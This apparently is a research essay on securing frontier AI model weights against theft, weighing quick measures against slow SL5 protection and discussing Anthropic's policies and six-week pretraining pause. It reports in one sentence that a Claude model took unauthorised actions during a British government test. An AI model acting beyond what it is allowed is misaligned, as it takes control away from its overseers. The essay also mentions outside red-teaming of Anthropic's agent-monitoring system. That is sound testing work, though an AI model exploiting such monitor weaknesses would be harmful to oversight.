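Studies of bicycle helmets conflict as well. In a 2016 experiment, Tim Gamble and Ian Walker asked 80 people to play a gambling game while wearing an eye tracker fixed to either a helmet or a baseball cap. The people in helmets took about 30 per cent more risk, although the helmets gave them no protection against losing. But Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour in 2019 and found that 18 did not support risk compensation, three supported it and two were mixed.

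A medical example comes closer to partial hardening. In 2018, Michael Traeger and colleagues pooled studies of men who took a drug that prevents HIV but not other sexually transmitted infections. While the men took the drug, their odds of rectal chlamydia were 59 per cent higher and their odds of any such infection were 24 per cent higher, though the second result was just compatible with no change. The drug still protected them well against HIV. The men were safer from one danger but apparently became more exposed to another, much as a developer that is safe from criminals might become more exposed to states.

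Most of this research finds that people offset at most part of a safety measure's benefit by taking more risk. Quick measures would backfire only if developers offset more than the whole benefit, which even Peltzman did not find for road deaths. But developers might well compensate more than drivers do. A driver who takes more risk may be the one who gets hurt, while most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the company. Drivers also learn caution from near misses, whereas a developer may never learn that a state has copied its model. These studies therefore make it seem unlikely that quick measures would backfire, but they do not rule it out.

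### Whether the proposed remedies work

The simplest remedy is for a developer to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. Anthropic already does this, so it is hard to claim that the company promises protection against states. The dispute over insiders shows that such a statement must also be precise. Anthropic could publish roughly how many people, including those at its cloud providers, fall outside its insider protections. A government would learn a great deal from knowing whether the figure was 100 or 3,000, while a thief would gain little.

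Outside testing is better at finding errors that the company doesn't know about. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, then revised its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. Outside reviewers can therefore influence what a company publishes.

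Anthropic's current rules protect the independence of such reviews fairly well. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, they receive a nearly complete report, and they can publish their disagreements. But a review is required only if the report both covers a model that can greatly speed up AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request one at other times, but thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August report. A separate yearly check covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, so the company could pass even if a state could easily steal its weights.

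Testing is also limited as a guide to security against states. A hired team of ten experts working for several months resembles an OC3 attacker. The developer learns something important if the team breaks in, but a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about how an operation with 1,000 people would fare, and it may leave the developer's managers feeling more secure. Testers could reduce that danger by giving themselves advantages that a state would have, such as an employee's log-in or a simulated zero-day, and reporting how much further these advantages got them.

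Published ratings would help governments most, because officials could compare companies without reading hundreds of pages. But a number alone could mislead them. "SL3" on a scale of five sounds respectable, even though RAND would expect a standard state operation to have a good chance of success against a company at that level. A rating should therefore name the weakest attacker it does not cover. The raters would also need access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic objected to the December ratings because the raters lacked this access.

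These remedies correct mistaken beliefs, but they don't restrain a developer that knows its weights are vulnerable and proceeds anyway. That requires a rule tying the decision to proceed to the level of protection, as Anthropic's policy did before version 3. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company now promises only to make a good argument and decides for itself whether the argument is good. The company's firmest remaining promise is to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors. thezvi thinks the most likely situation is a close race against a less careful rival, for which the policy contains no commitment.

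A binding rule would also need protection against last-minute changes. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy as late as the day it takes effect. If six months' notice had been required, the company could still have narrowed its insider standard in May 2025, but it could not have released Opus 4 under the narrower standard eight days later.

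## What partial protection is worth if the best attackers can still succeed

Suppose a top-tier operation (OC5) will eventually get the weights, whatever security measures a developer adopts in the next few months. Those measures could still reduce the number of other thieves who get a copy and delay the top-tier theft. How much this is worth depends on the kind of harm a stolen model would do, and on whether the quick work helps or holds up the slower measures that might one day keep such an operation out.

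### Fewer thieves

A model held by two or three governments poses different dangers from the same model held by dozens of criminal groups, companies and smaller states. Nevo, who expects AI itself to strengthen attackers with few resources, based the proposal for a national security programme on a similar distinction. The programme would protect AI systems from "the overwhelming majority of threat actors" and prepare protection against the most capable states in case it became necessary.

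The number of holders matters most to someone who fears that one of them will do something terrible with the model. In an invented example where each holder has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster, the yearly risk is about 6 per cent with three holders and about 55 per cent with forty. The example treats all holders alike, but a government has territory and trade that others can threaten, and it may already have weapons as destructive as anything the model could help it make. Other governments can also negotiate with two or three known holders, but not with dozens of groups they can't identify.

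The small group may grow, because each state with a copy has to guard it. If each of three states had a 10 per cent chance a year of losing its copy to someone else, the chance of at least one loss would be 27 per cent in the first year and 61 per cent within three years. A state would want to keep the model to itself, but would have to let laboratories and contractors work with it to get much use out of it.

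Keeping criminals out is partly another form of delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Some Chinese companies publish their weights, so a group that fails to steal an American model may be able to download something comparable about a year later. Having fewer thieves also doesn't help someone whose main fear is that a rival state will catch up, if that state is one of the two or three with a copy.

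### How far behind a thief stays

If a model is 26 weeks ahead of anything a rival state can build, and the state steals it after one week, the state gets the model 25 weeks earlier than it would have through its own research. If the theft takes 13 weeks, the state gets it only 13 weeks earlier. The delay removes nearly half the benefit even though the theft succeeds in both cases, and after 26 weeks the state would have nothing left to gain.

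The advantage a state gains from a single theft fades as the developer builds better models, but a state that steals every new model stays behind by a fixed amount of time. If the developer finishes a better model each month and each theft takes three months, the state gets March's model in June and April's in July. If each theft takes a week, the state is always one week behind, however poor its own research is. Its lag is the time it would need to steal a model or to build one, whichever is shorter.

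The time each theft takes therefore matters more than the time the first one takes. An intruder might spend nine months getting in, but if it then stays unnoticed, stealing each later model takes only as long as copying it, which is 23 days for two terabytes at 1 megabyte a second. To keep the lag long, a developer has to remove intruders as well as slow them down. Short-lived credentials and regular searches for signs of intrusion help because they can force an intruder to break in again.

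Defenders also have more chances to notice theft when it is repeated. At the discovery rate that Mandiant's espionage cases suggest, they have about a 12 per cent chance of noticing one 23-day copy, but about a 55 per cent chance of noticing at least one of six such copies.

If the state is short of elite teams, its lag grows further. If a team chooses its target at the start of a three-month operation and can't begin another until that one ends, the state's stolen model will be between three and six months old.

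### Why a month counts for more when AI speeds up research

When research moves faster, the same lag in months leaves the thief further behind. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The table shows how many times more efficient the developer's methods would have become by the time the thief got a model, at that pace and at two faster paces that AI might make possible.

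| Time before the thief gets the model | Past pace | Twice the past pace | Ten times the past pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| One month | 1.09 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Three months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 13 |

A three-month lag is a minor handicap at the past pace of progress but a severe one at ten times that pace. The thief also has to wait longer before it can use the stolen model to speed up its own research. But the last column is a long extrapolation from a historical trend. Ten times as much research labour from AI might not produce ten times as much progress, because experiments also take computing power and time.

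*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a rough idea of how such delays add up. It uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate what would happen if developers waited before letting each new model help with their research. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days.

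A thief who gets every new model 60 days late is in a similar position. The total delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait recurs with each model, but it stays modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A thief with enough chips can likewise keep working with the last model it stole.

### When delay is worth little

Delaying a theft does little to reduce a danger that doesn't fade with time. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a copy stolen in June would be about as dangerous as one stolen in March, unless defenders used the three months to prepare. Preparing for hacking is more realistic, but open-source software is fixed very slowly, which suggests that many defenders would get little done in three months.

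A second developer with weaker security can also cancel most of the benefit. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the leader's defences increase the time needed to steal its weights from one week to three months, but a company three weeks behind still loses its weights within a week. The state can steal from that company and be four weeks behind the leader instead of three months. A developer's quick measures are therefore worth more if its closest competitors adopt them too.

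A state could also limit how far it falls behind by stealing research ideas, even if stealing the weights took a very long time. RAND identified 44 ways a thief might reach the weights.

A developer that stops improving its models gives a slow thief time to catch up. If it paused for a year and stealing its best model took three months, the thief would be level with it for the remaining nine. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, nevertheless see an advantage in slower American development, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal.

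### What the focus on weights cost Anthropic

Quick measures also take up engineers' time. Karnofsky (2026) describes this trade-off in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He works at Anthropic and led the revision of its safety policy that ended the company's commitment to pause if its protections fell short.

According to Karnofsky, the old policy pushed Anthropic to expand its capacity for security work and do more to protect its weights. Much of the effort went into a few measures, especially the egress limits. He calls these limits "a pretty good bet" but accepts that others may disagree. He also worries that the focus on weights led the company to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, meaning the many small improvements that make a company harder to attack whatever the attacker wants.

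Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed that even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the standard didn't cover such employees, and he thinks Anthropic probably met this weaker standard even without the egress limits. If he is right, Anthropic built the limits, its most experimental control, for a requirement it may already have met. They could still be useful against attackers the standard didn't cover, but then Anthropic should judge them by how much they slow those attackers.

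Karnofsky says that companies neglect mostly other quick work, rather than slow measures. Retiring old systems and fixing careless settings takes months and closes openings that someone could use to steal weights. Anthropic did a good deal of this in the security push it began in April 2026, less than two months after his essay. That looks like a correction in the direction he wanted, although the company also tightened its limits on outgoing traffic.

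Karnofsky is much more pessimistic about keeping states out. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach the thresholds at which people expected the old policy to require protection against state programmes. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either unilaterally. With the target so far out of reach, he writes, the company could gamble on long shots, or it could improve its security gradually and hope that it would not have to meet the requirement soon.

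Karnofsky had pushed for the policy revision for about a year, so he had a stake in concluding that the old target was unachievable. But a critic of Anthropic agreed that it was. In the first long reply under Karnofsky's essay, the critic recalled repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that nobody could achieve such protection, and being told that the company was on track. The critic accused Anthropic of breaking a promise and of misjudging what it could achieve.

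### The case for building full protection

Others think developers and governments should build protection against states even though it will be slow and expensive. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, argued in early 2024 that the leading companies need SL5 because the most capable states will probably make them priority targets. He guessed that reaching it would take about a third of a company's AI budget, and cited a suggestion that the research might take five years. He thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3 or SL4, but that SL5 would require heavy government involvement. He still considered the problem one of the more solvable in AI safety, because it needs engineering, money and skilled people more than new science.

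Ladish also suspected that states had already stolen some models, and thought the world was lucky that those models weren't powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, the important question is whether strong protection will arrive before the models that most need it.

In an online exchange, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that for AI that speeds up research tenfold, he wanted security with an 80 to 90 per cent chance of holding for two years against one of China's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year. Soon afterwards, he wanted similar protection for research secrets and against outsiders secretly running the model on the developer's own computers.

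A sceptic who had worked in formal security replied that nobody could protect a file in regular use that well. In the sceptic's experience, organisations that learn what a high level of assurance requires refuse to do it, install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. The sceptic thought they would probably do the same with RAND's requirements for isolation and trustworthy suppliers. The sceptic preferred preparing for the consequences of theft, but doubted that companies would do so, because they would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

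Even meeting Greenblatt's target would leave a lot of risk. If three developers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping its weights secure for two years, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least one lost its weights. With a 90 per cent chance each, the figure would be 27 per cent. So preparing for theft makes sense even for someone who believes developers can reach SL5.

Much of the disagreement is about how risk falls as security improves. Karnofsky looks for the largest reduction in risk that doesn't require unacceptable sacrifices, and rejects the view that developers must either do dramatically better than anyone now plans or face almost certain disaster. Partial protection would be nearly worthless if that view were right, as it would be for a model so powerful that a single theft by a single state decided the outcome. The view is a poor guide when the harm also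 depends on how many thieves there are, how far behind they are or how many models they steal.

### Nevo's sprint and RAND's secure data centres

Nevo's proposed national sprint would make full protection available without forcing developers to adopt it immediately. Over two to three years, the White House would coordinate agencies' work on secure hardware and software, staff vetting, buildings and threat intelligence. Nevo argues that companies won't do enough alone, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on others and a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind its competitors. Many of the projects would be useful even without the full programme.

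The first buildings would be small pilot facilities that could run models but not carry out their main training. In an emergency, they could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private companies would help operate them.

Nevo also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and deception. These exercises could provide the best evidence of whether quick measures slow a state attacker, because a hired team can't imitate everything an intelligence service does. The government could begin them before any new building is ready.

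RAND's August 2026 design for secure data centres makes an emergency refuge more credible. The design combines strictly separated systems, devices that let data pass in only one direction, and mathematical checks of the most sensitive components. Its researchers aim to reach SL5 with existing technology. This qualifies, at least for finished models with few users, RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

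But the design covers only running a trained model, not training it. A state could copy the weights during training or before the developer moved them, and moving them later would not undo the theft. The design's value is therefore limited by how well the model was protected beforehand, and for the next few years that protection will consist largely of quick measures.

### Which quick measures carry over to SL5

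In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force shares some of Karnofsky's pessimism. It expects that, on developers' current path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. It therefore proposes starting the slowest work now, so that a developer could put full protection into effect within three to six months of deciding to. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues promise only that this can be done within six months, and they concentrate on work that developers must plan years ahead.

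Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an addition to existing high-security practice, most of which a developer would also need. Several of the quick measures reappear in the draft in a stricter form. Entries marked "J" in the table are judgements based on the draft's design.

| Quick measure | What becomes of it at SL5 |
|---|---|
| Two-party approval | Carries over, and one of the two people must hold the highest level of private vetting |
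| Approved programs only | Carries over, and only tested and digitally signed code runs near the weights |
| Weights in few places | Carries over, and each protected enclave occupies a single site |
| Central logging with alerts | Carries over, with records that reveal tampering |
| Egress limit in software | Hardware replaces it, but the knowledge of what data must leave carries over (J) |
| Security keys and short-lived credentials | Remain useful on the company's ordinary systems (J) |
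| Rules for reaching weights from approved outside networks | Probably discarded for the most sensitive models, whose network has no outside connection (J) |
| Turnstiles and tents in existing offices | Probably discarded where purpose-built, shielded rooms replace them (J) |

The egress limit changes the most between the quick version and SL5. The quick version slows the thief so that staff have time to notice. At SL5, hardware would limit outgoing data so tightly that stealing the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. For the theft of a two-terabyte file to take a year, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to an average of about 63 kilobytes a second, or 5.5 gigabytes a day. If the thief could compress the file a hundredfold, the limit would have to be about 55 megabytes a day.

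Researchers could work under such a limit only if very little data needed to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them out, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. A developer can start learning to work this way now by setting a software limit on one internal cluster.

Reducing the number of copies is also early progress towards SL5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own computers, and expected companies to confine weights to data centres. Developers that wait until they decide to adopt SL5 would have to find all those copies during the six months.

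Quick measures that SL5 makes unnecessary for one model may remain useful for others. Thiergart and colleagues envision SL5 for models that a developer uses mainly for its own research. The developer would still want to sell other models over the internet, which rules out an isolated network, so quick measures would remain an important part of protecting those models.

The slow measures will still take years, and parts of their design are unsettled. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can ever vet its staff well enough without government help. They also doubt whether developers could train a model across several sites if large transfers of weights had to travel on encrypted drives. These are good reasons to begin the slow work early. A well-funded developer should be able to take the quick measures at the same time, because most of the engineers who install log-in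 controls are not the people who build data centres or design chips.

### What Anthropic could do in six weeks

In the essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay runs from November to January, at least six weeks, mainly to give the company time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. In September, Nolan (2026) reported an earlier pause of several weeks that did follow incidents, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

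Six weeks should be enough for Anthropic to remove many people's standing access, shorten log-in sessions and rehearse an emergency cutoff, judging by how long quick measures usually take. It could also tighten the egress limit on the cluster that will train the model. It probably couldn't close every gap in its logging, and it certainly couldn't replace its chips or buildings.

Some of the security work can continue after training begins, since the weights are worth little early on. It still helps to finish the strictest rules before training, because researchers would otherwise get used to looser ones. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment projects. That is a substantial commitment, but it is little evidence of how much effort is going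 into protecting the weights.

How much a six-week delay reduces Anthropic's lead over a rival state depends on how that state gets its models. If it builds its own, Anthropic loses six weeks, which is between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. If it steals each new model from Anthropic, the delay doesn't reduce the lead, because the state has to wait for the model too.

Suppose that Anthropic is 26 weeks ahead of what the state can build, but the state can steal each model within a week, so it is only one week behind. If six weeks of security work made each theft take 13 weeks, Anthropic's lead over what the state could build would shrink to 20 weeks, but the state would be 13 weeks behind instead of one. If the work didn't slow the state at all, the state would still be one week behind, and Anthropic would have lost six weeks of its lead, but only over competitors that don't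 steal. Six weeks of work probably wouldn't slow a top-tier operation from one week to 13, but it might stop a standard state operation (OC4) from stealing the models at all.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks it doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risks from AI very small would require many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary.

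In February, Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, but slow measures take much longer than that. Ten consecutive delays of that length would bring Anthropic only to January 2028, the start of the period in which the SL5 Task Force hopes full protection will be possible.
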